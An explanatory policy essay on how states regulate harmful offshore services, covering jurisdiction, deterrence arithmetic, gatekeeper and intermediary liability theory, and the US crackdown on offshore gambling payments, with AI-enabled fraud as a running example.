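# Regulating Harmful Conduct or Enabling Services When AI Can Be Offshored

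## Who a law can reach when a service sits abroad

A firm can run an online casino, a spam operation, a cryptocurrency exchange or an AI model from one country and serve or harm people in another. The country where the harm occurs can respond with two broad kinds of rule. A conduct rule, such as a law against fraud or hacking, punishes the person or firm that does the harm, whatever tools they used. An enabling-service rule puts a duty or a ban on a firm whose service makes the harm possible, for example by ordering banks to refuse payments to unlicensed casinos. Most firms under such duties are intermediaries that stand between the wrongdoer and the victim, such as banks, web hosts, phone carriers, app stores, cloud firms and AI model providers. States have used both kinds of rule against offshore services since the 1990s.

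The people and firms these rules target can often move. A haven is a jurisdiction that hosts services other states restrict and gives those states little help. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how a business operates so that stricter rules do not apply to it, as when a casino incorporates in a haven from the start. Displacement occurs when enforcement moves harm to another provider, place or method instead of stopping it.

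Much fraud now crosses borders. Fraud makes up 45% of the crime that the national survey counts in England and Wales, and the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) reports that over two-thirds of cases have an international element. The measured share involving AI is still small. According to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), the FBI received 22,364 complaints linked to AI that year, with $893 million in losses. That was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses that cybercrime victims reported to the FBI. The true share is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell that AI wrote the messages they received.

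### One fraud, four countries

In an invented case, a seller in country B offers subscriptions to an AI agent, a system that uses tools, accounts or money to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This agent phones people, poses as their bank and talks them into moving their savings. It runs on a model that a company in country C trained, on servers that the seller rents in country D, and subscribers pay by card. One subscriber uses it on a retired teacher in country A, who loses all their savings. Which of these people and companies can country A's law reach?

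The subscriber did the harm, and if the subscriber lives in A, the police can make an ordinary arrest. The seller is harder to reach. A can charge the seller, but its police cannot make arrests in B, so they must wait for B to hand the seller over or for the seller to travel. Waiting sometimes works. Money Laundering News' *Scam Center Strike Force Targets Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (2026) describes two men whom US prosecutors charged over a scam compound in Myanmar. After the authorities seized the compound, the men tried to start again in Cambodia, an instance of displacement. Thai police arrested them for immigration violations in 2026 when they tried to go back.

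If the server company in D also does business in A, a court in A can order it to hand over or close the seller's account. Similarly, US authorities seized a cloud computing account that held the back-end systems of subsidiaries of the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, CyberScoop reported. A has fewer options if D is a haven. The US Department of Justice has indicted three Russians and two hosting companies for running the infrastructure behind attacks on American institutions, and described them as operating from an "overseas haven". Earlier US sanctions had cut them off from the American financial system but left them free.

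The model company in country C never dealt with the teacher, but country A can still fine it or put duties on it if it sells in A. The company can also close the seller's account once it knows what the account is for. It can't do this if the seller uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, because there is no account to close.

The card payments are an easier target, since card networks and their member banks operate in A and want to keep doing so. The firms that serve the teacher directly are easier still to reach. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. In the first year they returned £173 million, 88% of the losses the scheme covered, according to the Home Office. The duty binds the bank wherever the fraudster lives, but the fraudster keeps the money.

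Real cases resemble the invented one. The FBI, Google and the network company Lumen broke up Outsider Enterprise, a China-based service. According to Tom's Hardware's *FBI and Google dismantle Chinese phishing service*, it sold kits for building fake bank and delivery pages from $88 a week. Google alleges in its complaint that the operators taught subscribers to get the code for these pages from Gemini, Google's own AI model. The FBI links the service to about 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses. Investigators targeted its servers and payment wallets, and a civil lawsuit accompanied the seizures.

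Whether the seller in B is a wrongdoer or an enabler depends on the law being applied. Under a fraud statute, the subscriber who deceives the teacher is the wrongdoer, and the seller is an enabler who supplies the means. If a statute bans the supply itself, the seller is the principal offender. The US Department of Justice used such a law against the Ukrainian operator of OnlyFake, a website that sold fake photos of passports and driving licences. He pleaded guilty in New York to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, and his customers' use of the pictures was a separate matter.

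The group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 was both a wrongdoer and an enabler. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses its members of using stolen customer credentials to break into AI services and of building tools to defeat those services' safeguards. They are the wrongdoers in the break-in, but they also enabled the deepfakes that other people made with the tools. So, unwillingly, did Microsoft, whose Azure OpenAI Service was among the targets. An argument about whether to regulate "the conduct" or "the service" can therefore concern the same firm, and it settles little until someone specifies the harm.

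### The hooks a state has over foreigners

International law leaves states a good deal of freedom to write rules for people abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* distinguishes three kinds of jurisdiction: prescribing law for certain persons or conduct, adjudicating cases under that law, and enforcing it, generally through police. To prescribe, a state needs only a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. Territory is the oldest such connection. The most important for offshore services is effects jurisdiction, a state's claim to apply its law to acts abroad that cause harm within its territory. The Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of this law reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, requires "a substantial effect" inside the state. A teacher's lost savings are an effect in A. It might be arguable whether a single loss is substantial,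 but a few thousand clearly would be.

States B, C and D have their own connections to the same fraud, and customary international law has no rule for ranking the competing claims to jurisdiction. The seller may be subject to four sets of laws, some of which conflict. Domestic law tends to set tighter limits on a statute's reach. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In *Abitron* (2023), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that without such an indication the relevant conduct must take place in the United States. A legislature that wants a statute to cover offshore services should therefore say so in the text.

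A state can interpret its territorial jurisdiction broadly. In foreign bribery cases, American prosecutors have claimed such jurisdiction over a foreign company because its emails passed through, and were stored on, servers in the United States.

To enforce a law against a service abroad, a state needs something it can physically or legally get hold of. A corporate presence in the country is the most dependable. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, which puts safety duties on websites and apps with British users. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that if the company has assets in the UK, Ofcom obtains a court judgment for the debt, and bailiffs can seize and sell those assets. If it has none, Ofcom must find people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some services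 have deliberately incorporated in places whose company registers reveal little.

Hoddinott and Storey, reporting for the broadcaster LBC, found that Ofcom had collected £55,000 of more than £3 million in fines, and that one company out of six had paid. Firms get at least 28 days to pay, which explains only part of the gap. City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* reported that the American forum 4chan had paid none of its earlier fines when Ofcom added £520,000, and did not intend to pay that either. By the end of June 2026, Ofcom had fined nine companies that were abroad or gave no location a total of £6.1 million. Ofcom withheld the amount it had collected from those fines in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

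European privacy regulators have also struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025), working with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid nothing towards roughly €100 million in penalties. Italy's share was €20 million, and three years later, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025), the Italian regulator was still seeking American help to notify the company formally. By contrast, regulators have been able to hold Google, Amazon and Meta to account, as those companies have offices in the EU.

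A state can also use access to its market as leverage. Under Section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom may ask a court for an order against firms that provide ancillary services to an offending site. Ofcom says a court could require payment providers and advertisers, among others, to withdraw, and internet providers to block the site. This rule on enabling services backs up a rule on conduct when the wrongdoer will not obey. However, Ofcom cannot seek a block merely because a fine is unpaid, and neither it nor a British court can shut a site down worldwide. The threat can still work. A suicide forum that press reports have linked to over 130 British deaths shut out UK visitors after enforcement action, though Ofcom has since said it will review its blocking powers.

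A state's strongest hold on a service abroad is through its banks and currency, at least if criminals want its money. In October 2025 Britain and the United States sanctioned the Prince Group network over scam centres in Cambodia. Britain froze London properties worth more than £125 million, and the Home Office credits the joint action with setting off investigations across Southeast Asia and a tougher Cambodian campaign against scams. In April 2026, as PBS's *U.S. launches sweeping crackdown on Southeast Asia cyberscams and sanctions Cambodian senator* reported, the US Treasury blocked the assets of Kok An, a sitting senator whom it calls a scam kingpin. A British or American court could not easily have tried a Cambodian senator. A small country whose currency criminals don't need could not have copied either measure alone.

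### The arithmetic of deterrence

Conduct rules work mainly by fear of punishment, and economists have a simple account of how much fear is enough. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. For Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the expected punishment is, to a first approximation, the chance of punishment times its size, so that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine weighs as much as a certain $100. If G is the gain, p the chance of punishment and F the penalty, the law deters when

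p × F > G, or equivalently F > G ÷ p.

Suppose the seller in B makes $100,000 from a year of selling, and A's law sets a penalty of $1 million. The penalty deters only if the chance of suffering it exceeds 10%. If A identifies one such seller in ten and can reach one in twenty of those, the chance is 0.5%, and the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. A could easily write that number into a statute, but it would struggle to collect it from someone who has never had $20 million and keeps what they do have in B. A penalty that nobody can collect counts as zero in the formula.

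If the offending continues for ten such years, the chance of at least one conviction rises to about 4.9%, but the gain rises to $1 million. A single penalty at the end would still have to exceed about $20 million to deter the offender.

The best British figures suggest that 0.5% may be too high. The Home Office counts over 4 million frauds against individuals in the year to September 2025 and 3,631 people sentenced for fraud, which is fewer than one person for every thousand offences. This ratio understates the risk to a fraudster who commits dozens of offences, but it also includes domestic offenders, who are easier to catch than foreign ones. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 study from the think tank Third Way, put arrests at under 1% of the cyber incidents reported to the US government each year. Both figures are crude, and neither isolates offenders abroad.

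Stigler objects to raising penalties further because, if a small theft and a large one bring the same ruinous sentence, the thief may as well commit the large one. Becker also notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of conviction has more effect than a change in the punishment, though he found no prominent theory that explained why. If they are right, a conduct rule is particularly ill-suited to the foreign seller, because A cannot easily raise the probability of conviction.

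States do sometimes recover large sums from scams. *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) describes an American crackdown with over 800 defendants, whose targets ranged from callers in a Georgia prison to scam compounds overseas. Such seizures can take an offender's proceeds even when the offender stays free, but only if the money is within the state's reach, so offenders have a reason to keep it elsewhere.

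### Raising the offender's costs

Stigler writes that society controls the cost of committing an offence as well as the penalty and the chance of detection. For example, a more complicated banknote is more expensive to forge convincingly. Disrupting online crime relies on the same idea and doesn't require an arrest. If a seller takes in $100,000 a year, spends $30,000 running the service and faces an expected punishment of $5,000 (a 0.5% chance of a $1 million penalty), $65,000 is left. If each takedown then costs the seller $10,000 in new servers, new payment accounts and lost subscribers, seven takedowns a year make the business unprofitable.

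At $1,000 a takedown, it would need more than sixty-five, and the seller would probably not be deterred. The effect depends on how hard the lost item is to replace. Disruption does the most damage at a chokepoint, a link in the supply chain that has few providers and that wrongdoers need and cannot quickly replace. A rented server is rarely a chokepoint, but a merchant account that accepts cards might be.

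Disruption can also harm a criminal group in ways its finances don't show. When a US court let Microsoft seize a website connected to Storm-2139, members of the group began to blame one another, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. More often, though, criminals adapt. The Home Office notes that fraudsters learned to persuade victims to hand over their one-time passcodes once banks made two-factor authentication standard, and reworded their scam texts when phone networks filtered them. Scam compounds have changed countries to escape raids, and investigators recently found one on the Isle of Man.

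The deterrence formula gives a different result for an intermediary. Suppose a card processor in A earns $3,000 a year from the seller's account, and a regulator has a 20% chance of noticing if the processor ignores its duty to drop such customers. A penalty of just over $15,000 makes compliance the more profitable choice, and A can collect it because the processor's office and bank balance are in A. This is the main reason to regulate intermediaries when wrongdoers are abroad.

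The main objection follows from the same numbers. If the penalty is $1 million, the processor expects to lose $200,000 for each bad customer it keeps and earns $3,000 in fees from each customer. It therefore does best to drop anyone it thinks is more than 1.5% likely to be a fraudster, and nearly all the customers it drops near that threshold will be honest. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies fail to count the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and here those costs fall on honest customers, who may never learn why they lost their accounts. Legislatures have argued since the 1990s over when an intermediary should be responsible for what its customers do. A processor that finds the duty too expensive may also move abroad.

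## The argument over law and borders online, 1986 to 2006

The legal theory of holding a processor liable for its customers' conduct predates the web. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), which discussed lawyers, accountants and employers, used the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Gatekeeper liability is therefore a form of enabling-service rule. Kraakman also set four conditions for using it, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applied to the internet.

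The misconduct must be serious, and the penalties a state can impose in practice must fail to deter it. The seller in country B meets the second condition because country A's police can rarely reach him, but a fraudster whom local police can easily arrest may not.

The gatekeeper must lack a strong enough reason of its own to stop the misconduct. A bank that bears its customers' fraud losses already has a motive to look for fraud, but a web host that collects fees from fraudsters and loses nothing from their fraud does not.

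The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Some securities deals cannot close without a lawyer's opinion or an audit, so a lawyer or auditor who refuses can stop a fraudulent one. Darrow (2014) explains in *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers* why doctors are weaker gatekeepers against drugs that barely work. Patients ask for drugs they have seen advertised, and doctors don't pay for what they prescribe and get much of their information from the manufacturers' sales staff. A company that rents out servers usually fails this condition because the customer can go to another company.

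Finally, the law must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A Montana shopkeeper barred from selling obscene material to minors can check a driving licence, but the operator of a busy message board would have to read every post and work out which were false.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, and he distinguished gatekeepers by what they do. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as a card processor does when it refuses casinos on a banned list. A chaperone watches a client through a long relationship, as an auditor does, and a whistleblower reports what it finds to the authorities. Offshoring mostly threatens the condition about market alternatives, because a gatekeeper in another country is one such alternative.

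### Could territorial law work online?

Ten years after Kraakman, the American lawyers Johnson and Post (1996) argued in *Law And Borders* that states would fail online whichever kind of rule they chose. They thought that there was too much electronic traffic for any government to inspect at its border, and that a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else. They also objected on grounds of legitimacy. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on foreign web pages that state residents opened. They replied that, by the same reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every website would be subject to every state's law.

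They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place whose users and system operators would make its rules. States would defer to those rules much as courts give effect to foreign law out of comity, the respect that one legal system shows another, provided the rules did not fundamentally impinge on the vital interests of people who never visit the place. This exception is large, because the retired teacher in country A has never agreed to the customs of any online community, and neither have most people whose savings or reputations suffer from what happens in one.

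Much of Goldsmith's reply in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) concerned people outside online groups. He granted that these groups could settle many matters among themselves by contract, but argued that criminal law and consumer protection exist partly to protect people who never signed the contract. He also saw nothing new in one state regulating acts in another. The US Supreme Court had already applied American competition law to London reinsurers because their conduct, though legal in England, had substantial effects in the United States.

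Goldsmith thought people exaggerated the risk that every website would be subject to a hundred legal systems, because a state can enforce its law against few people abroad. Extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both countries. An online bookseller in Seattle has little to fear from Singapore's obscenity law if it has no staff or money in Singapore.

This limit also helps people evade regulation, and Goldsmith's answer to evasion is the part of his article that matters most for offshore services. He argued that a state can regulate people and equipment within its territory to control the local effects of what happens elsewhere. It can punish local users, require local access providers to screen content, regulate hardware and software, or regulate the banks that make the transactions possible. These measures would be imperfect, but they would only have to make the activity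 difficult or expensive enough to reduce it to an acceptable level. Goldsmith admitted that whether they would do so was an unresolved empirical question. He also confined his argument to whether states could legitimately regulate, and took no position on whether they should.

Both sides used CompuServe, an American online service with offices in Germany, as an example. In December 1995 Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute it over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Sceptics of regulation saw this as one state's law affecting people in other countries. Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then gave German customers software to block the groups themselves and began looking for a filter that would work only in Germany. He expected such filters to become cheaper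 and better, and national borders to reappear online as a result.

### Yahoo! in Paris

A French court tested the two positions in 2000. Yahoo! ran an auction service where people sold Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbids displaying for sale. The company's French site complied, but anyone in France could open its American site. Two French associations sued, one against racism and antisemitism and the other for Jewish students. In May 2000 Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo! to make the auctions inaccessible from France.

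Yahoo! replied, much as Johnson and Post would have, that this was technically impossible. The judge appointed three experts, who estimated that the company could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked users to declare their nationality. Yahoo! was already showing visitors from France advertisements in French. In November the judge gave it three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

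From France's point of view, the United States was the haven in this dispute. In January 2001 Yahoo! banned Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, but said the French order was not the reason. It also asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, and the court did so that November on free-speech grounds. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling whether an American court could enforce such an order. The French associations never tried to collect the penalties.

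The experts' estimate supports Goldsmith on what was technically feasible, since a block that stops most users is much better than none. Yahoo!'s worldwide ban gives Johnson and Post some support on spillover, because American collectors lost a marketplace that was lawful where they lived. The case is weak evidence for either side on enforcement. Bad publicity may have influenced Yahoo! more than the fine did, and the company had a French subsidiary to protect. A site with no office in France, no French advertisers and no reputation to protect could have ignored Judge Gomez's order.

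### Elephants and mice

In 1998 Peter Swire, an American law professor, used elephants and mice as a metaphor for how easily the law can reach different online operators. *Elephants and mice revisited* (Swire 2005) describes elephants as large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful and have thick skins, but they cannot hide, so they will probably have to obey the law. Mice are small, mobile operators, such as pornography sites and copyright violators, that can reopen as soon as a host evicts them, or move offshore. Swire wrote that it is hard to stop one mouse and that there is rarely only one.

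Swire used "mice" to mean small, mobile actors who are hard to regulate, and he thought the early internet pioneers had them in mind when they declared national law powerless. He conceded that his own 1998 list of legal problems had almost entirely missed computer crime. By 2005 his examples of mice included hackers, virus writers, phishing gangs and spammers.

Under this metaphor, a conduct rule should work on elephants. This fits the record in Europe, where regulators have held the American technology giants to account but Clearview AI has paid them nothing. Against mice, a conduct rule should lead to occasional arrests, with new offenders steadily replacing those caught. An enabling-service rule should work on mice only where they depend on an elephant, such as a card network, so the size of an offender's suppliers matters more than the size of the offender.

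### The cheapest preventer

Mann and Belzley (2005), in *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability*, argued that the duty should fall on the supplier that can prevent the harm most cheaply, whether or not it is at fault. The economics of accident law calls this party the "least cost avoider". Courts had been asking how far an intermediary took part in the wrong and excusing the passive ones, but Mann and Belzley thought passivity was irrelevant. If a card network could stop a given amount of harm for $50,000 and web hosts would have to spend $400,000 to do the same, the duty should go to the card network.

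They argued that the internet had made intermediaries better candidates for regulation because it was easier to identify the intermediary behind a large class of transactions, cheaper for intermediaries to monitor users, and harder to find the users themselves. A legislature could make intermediaries pay damages, require them to remove material after a complaint, or give them a "hot list" of parties they must not serve.

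Mann and Belzley then compared internet providers, payment firms and auction sites as gatekeepers against counterfeit goods, gambling and child pornography. They found payment firms especially suitable, because the market was highly concentrated and an illicit business would struggle to find another way to be paid. Offshore casinos later disguised their card payments to get around blocks on gambling payments. Mann and Belzley doubted that holding intermediaries liable would add much against viruses, spam, phishing and hacking, since market incentives were already pushing these firms to fight them. Peer-to-peer networks also weakened the case for liability, because users who can deal directly with one another need no intermediary.

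The least-cost-avoider principle doesn't always place responsibility on the most obvious firm. *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig, 2024) uses it to argue that actors other than the platforms should bear much of the responsibility for harmful social media content. The result depends on the cost estimates, and an estimate that leaves out the costs to honest customers will make almost any duty look cheap.

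Goldsmith returned to the subject in 2006 in *Who Controls the Internet?*, written with Tim Wu, another law professor. They drew on a decade of events to argue that borders were returning to the internet, both because governments had learned to press local intermediaries and because users wanted services in their own language and suited to where they lived. Although they did not expect governments to catch every offender, they argued that a service hiding from the courts competes badly with a lawful rival because it cannot easily advertise, sign contracts or win the trust of ordinary customers. This may not hold for a criminal enterprise, which has no lawful rival.

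### The case for immunity

While scholars were arguing for gatekeeper liability, legislatures were exempting many gatekeepers from it. In the United States the exemption grew out of two libel cases. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was only the distributor of a newsletter and so was not liable for its contents. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy, a rival service that screened its message boards to keep them suitable for families, was a publisher and could be liable for what an anonymous user wrote about an investment firm. The legal scholars Perry and Zarsky point out that the two rulings together rewarded services for not moderating at all. They add that at least some of the statements about the firm later turned out to be true.

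Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A service can now remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest. Courts soon read the section as also ruling out the more limited liability that distributors had faced. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

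In 1998 Congress chose a middle course for copyright, protecting hosts that promptly remove infringing material after a complaint. The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 took a similar approach to unlawful content of all kinds. It protects firms that merely carry or temporarily store data, and hosts unless they learn of something illegal and fail to act. It also forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor users.

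Defenders of these rules worry most about over-removal. If a host can be held liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it will take it down. *Who Do You Sue?*, a study of state and platform power over speech, argues that even laws aimed only at unlawful material lead platforms to remove controversial but legal speech. Complaint systems also invite abuse. Zittrain recounts how Diebold, a maker of voting machines, used copyright notices to suppress leaked emails about its machines' weaknesses. Swarthmore College made its students take the emails down. The students sued, and Diebold paid $125,000 for knowingly misrepresenting its rights. However, few targets of false notices will go to court.

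Cost is a separate objection. Zittrain notes that a duty to screen for indecent material could have led services to close their chat rooms or charge far more for them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, argued in *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) that both liability and filtering duties make firms less willing to host other people's speech. Critics answer that blanket immunity ignores efficiency because it excuses even the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. Holland, in *In Defense of Online Intermediary Immunity*, rejects that criticism and values immunity for letting online communities develop their own norms.

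A formal model on The Laboratorium (2023), a law professor's blog, helps show when each side is right. In the model, a platform knows only how likely each item is to be harmful, and it can remove the item, leave it up, or pay to find out whether it is harmful. The card processor that drops anyone more than 1.5% likely to be a fraudster has no way to check. If a $500 check would reveal whether a customer is a fraudster, the processor does best to check everyone whose likelihood of fraud is between about 0.25% and 83%, and the honest customers in that range keep their accounts. If the check costs more than the $3,000 a customer brings in, the processor never makes it.

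A message board that earns a fraction of a cent from a post can't pay anyone to spend a minute judging it, so liability would push the board to delete whatever looked doubtful. Under full immunity, the board loses nothing by keeping a post that is almost certainly harmful. The case for immunity is therefore strongest for services that carry huge numbers of low-value items. It is much weaker for a bank or cloud firm that could afford to examine a paying customer's business.

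### What the theories predict

These arguments can be tested against the results of later enforcement. If Johnson and Post were right about evasion, blocking and local duties should barely change how many residents use a forbidden service, because both the service and its users can easily get around them. If Goldsmith was right, use should fall noticeably even while the suppliers remain free abroad. Counting closed websites would not show who was right, because their customers may have moved to new sites.

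Swire's metaphor implies that larger firms and those with more local presence would comply more and pay more in fines, and that small operators would reappear soon after each takedown. Mann and Belzley's argument implies that duties on payment firms would achieve more than duties on hosts or internet providers, though this advantage would shrink if wrongdoers found another way to get paid. Their argument also implies that new liability would do little against spam and phishing.

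Defenders of immunity predict that liability will harm lawful users. The harm should be worst where each customer brings in little money and is expensive to check. A fair test of this prediction has to count the lawful users who lose accounts or have posts removed, but enforcement statistics seldom include them.

The Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of file-sharing software, and newer peer-to-peer programs had no central service to shut down. Zittrain expected that those who wanted control would next ask software developers to write programs that the developers could recall or alter after a user misused them.

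## Offshore gambling in the United States, 1998 to 2011

The United States tried regulating both online betting and the payment services that enabled it. From 1998, federal prosecutors charged people who ran offshore betting sites, and from about 2000, American banks refused card payments to the sites. In 2006 Congress required banks to refuse these payments, but the requirement took effect only in 2010.

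### Bookmakers in Antigua

In 1996 Jay Cohen left a trading firm in San Francisco, moved to Antigua, where bookmaking was legal, and founded the World Sports Exchange with other Americans. Customers in the United States wired at least $300 to an account on the island and then bet on American sports by phone or online. The firm advertised across America and collected about $5.3 million from American customers in one fifteen-month period, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Cohen* (Keenan, 2001). FBI agents in New York opened accounts and placed bets, and prosecutors charged Cohen in March 1998.

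Prosecutors used the Wire Act, a 1961 statute that forbids betting businesses to transmit bets, or information that helps people place them, across state or national borders. The maximum sentence is two years. The Act exempts betting information sent between two places where betting is legal. Cohen argued that his customers' money was already in Antigua, so the bets took place there and only information crossed the border. The court disagreed, holding that a customer in New York placed a bet by asking for it and hearing the firm accept, and that the exemption would not apply anyway because betting was unlawful in New York. Cohen received a 21-month sentence.

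An Antiguan licence was therefore no defence, but the ruling could be enforced only against people whom American police could arrest. Salon (2000) reported that prosecutors charged 21 people from nine offshore sites in 1998. Cohen was the only partner in his firm who returned to face trial. His partners Schillinger and Ware stayed in Antigua, where Today's *Americans stranded in paradise* found their business booming. They were unlikely to be extradited because their business was legal there, but they could not safely go home.

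Executives who travelled through the United States took a larger risk. According to Gambling and the Law, the website of law professor I. Nelson Rose, the authorities arrested the head of BetOnSports in Dallas as he changed planes between England and Costa Rica, and the head of SportingBet at JFK airport in New York under a Louisiana law. Owners who avoided American airports faced little risk of arrest, and by 2002 there were about 1,800 gambling sites outside the United States.

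### How a bank refuses a bet

American banks were much easier for US authorities to reach than the owners of offshore gambling sites. *Internet Gambling* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, describes how the banks blocked payments.

A Visa or MasterCard payment involves two banks. The acquiring bank signs up the merchant, in this case the casino, and the issuing bank supplies the gambler's card. From about 1998, Visa and MasterCard required online casinos to send the issuing bank two codes with a payment request, one for the type of business and one marking an online sale. An issuing bank that received the gambling code together with the online code could decline the payment. The codes did not show whether a bet was legal or where the cardholder was, so a bank that blocked these payments also declined payments from Americans visiting countries that allowed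 online gambling.

No statute required banks to block online gambling payments. They began doing so because the legal status of online gambling was unclear and because gamblers who lost money were refusing to pay their card bills. One bank sued a cardholder over her gambling debts, and she countersued, arguing that the bank should not have let her use the card for something her state prohibited. Under the settlement, the gambling sites had to pay her debts. GAO interviewed eight large issuing banks, which handled more than 80% of American spending on Visa and MasterCard, and all eight had begun blocking between early 2000 and June 2002. By Kraakman's test, these banks did not need gatekeeper liability, since they had their own reasons to refuse the payments.

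Citibank, which had about 12% of the American card market, agreed to block gambling payments only after an investigation by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer. Under the June 2002 settlement, it also paid $400,000 to groups that help problem gamblers, the Las Vegas Sun (2002) reported. Citibank applied the block in every state, so New York's investigation affected its customers nationwide. Anthony Cabot, a gaming lawyer in Las Vegas, thought the agreement would have little effect on offshore gambling. He said most other large banks had already stopped processing these payments, and the casinos would look for new payment systems, probably offshore.

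The casinos' simplest evasion was to send the wrong code. Some signed up with an acquiring bank as another kind of business, or left out the online code. Others sent their payments through a different merchant's account and gave that merchant a share, a practice the banks called factoring. Gamblers could also pay a casino through an online payment provider such as PayPal, and the issuing bank often could not tell what the money was for. Bank officials admitted they caught some disguised payments only by chance.

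Most of the acquiring banks that served casinos were foreign, but they still had to follow the card associations' rules. Starting in November 2001, one of the two associations made dummy payments at gambling sites and fined acquiring banks up to $25,000 for each merchant outlet that used the wrong code. By the time of GAO's report, it had collected more than $100,000 in penalties from six banks. One issuing bank said it had reversed hundreds of thousands of miscoded payments and put several gambling operators out of business. Enforcers later used the same kind of pressure on merchants' banks to fight spam.

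### What the blocking achieved

GAO randomly sampled 202 addresses from a list of 1,783 gambling sites and found 162 of them live in the summer of 2002. About 86% of the live sites advertised that they accepted Visa, 85% MasterCard, 67% PayPal and 47% Western Union. GAO did not test whether payments would go through, and some casino operators estimated that banks were refusing four in five card requests. The PayPal figure was soon out of date, because eBay announced in July 2002 that it would buy PayPal and end its gambling business.

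Analysts at the investment bank Bear Stearns estimated that card blocking could cut the industry's growth in 2003 from 43% to 20%, leaving worldwide revenue at $4.2 billion instead of $5.0 billion. Even with blocking, revenue would have grown from the roughly $3.5 billion that both forecasts imply for 2002. These forecasts are weak evidence of what blocking achieved, since they come from one bank and were made before 2003 began.

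Later growth was much faster in at least online poker, where revenue rose from $82 million in 2000 to over $2 billion in 2005, according to Stewart (2006), a lawyer who wrote for the American Gaming Association, the casinos' trade body. Estimates of the whole American market were rough. Stewart's law firm, Ropes & Gray, said in *David Stewart Examines Policy Implications of Internet Gambling* (2006) that Americans bet more than $4 billion online in 2005, while American RadioWorks cited an estimate that they spent $6 billion.

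PartyGaming, a poker and casino company based in Gibraltar, grew during this period partly by deceiving banks. It later admitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that it began disguising its customers' card payments in 2001 (*Internet Gambling Company PartyGaming PLC Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement with U.S.*, 2009). When it listed its shares in London in 2005, about 88% of its customers were American.

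### The 2006 Act and its narrow rules

Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in the early hours of 30 September 2006. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, had attached it to a port security bill (Batt 2021, *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment*), and President Bush signed it on 13 October.

The Act combines a conduct rule for gambling businesses with an enabling-service rule for payment firms. A gambling business that knowingly accepts card payments, transfers or cheques for unlawful online gambling commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Banks and other payment firms must follow regulators' rules for stopping such payments, but they face criminal charges under the Act only if they are directly involved in running a gambling site. The Act does not make it a crime to place a bet. It leaves the definition of unlawful gambling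 to other federal and state laws, and it exempts state-authorised bets made within a single state, which left room for states to license online gambling later.

Congress gave the Federal Reserve and the Treasury 270 days to write the payment rules, but they took more than two years. The final rules, issued in November 2008, covered five payment systems. Card networks had to use merchant codes or something similar to block gambling payments, as most large banks already did. Money transmitters such as PayPal and Western Union had to find out what business their customers were in and look for suspicious payment patterns.

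The rules for cheques, wire transfers and automated bank transfers were much narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) and Its Implementing Regulations* explains that they applied mainly to institutions that might deal directly with a gambling business. A bank opening an account for a business had to judge how likely the business was to be an online casino. If the bank could not rule that out, it had to obtain a certificate that the customer did not run one, or proof that the customer's gambling was lawful. This was a know-your-customer check, which requires a firm to establish who its customers are before serving them.

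The regulators had practical reasons for these limits. The machine-readable codes on a cheque identify the bank, the account, the cheque number and the amount, but not the payee. A bank wiring money abroad for a customer cannot easily tell what the payment is for. According to *New Internet Gaming Regulations* (Rose, 2009), regulators considered making banks ask, but realised that every customer would deny sending money to an illegal casino. They also refused to publish a list of unlawful sites similar to the "hot list" Mann and Belzley had suggested, because the legality of a bet depends on where the bettor is and which state's law applies.

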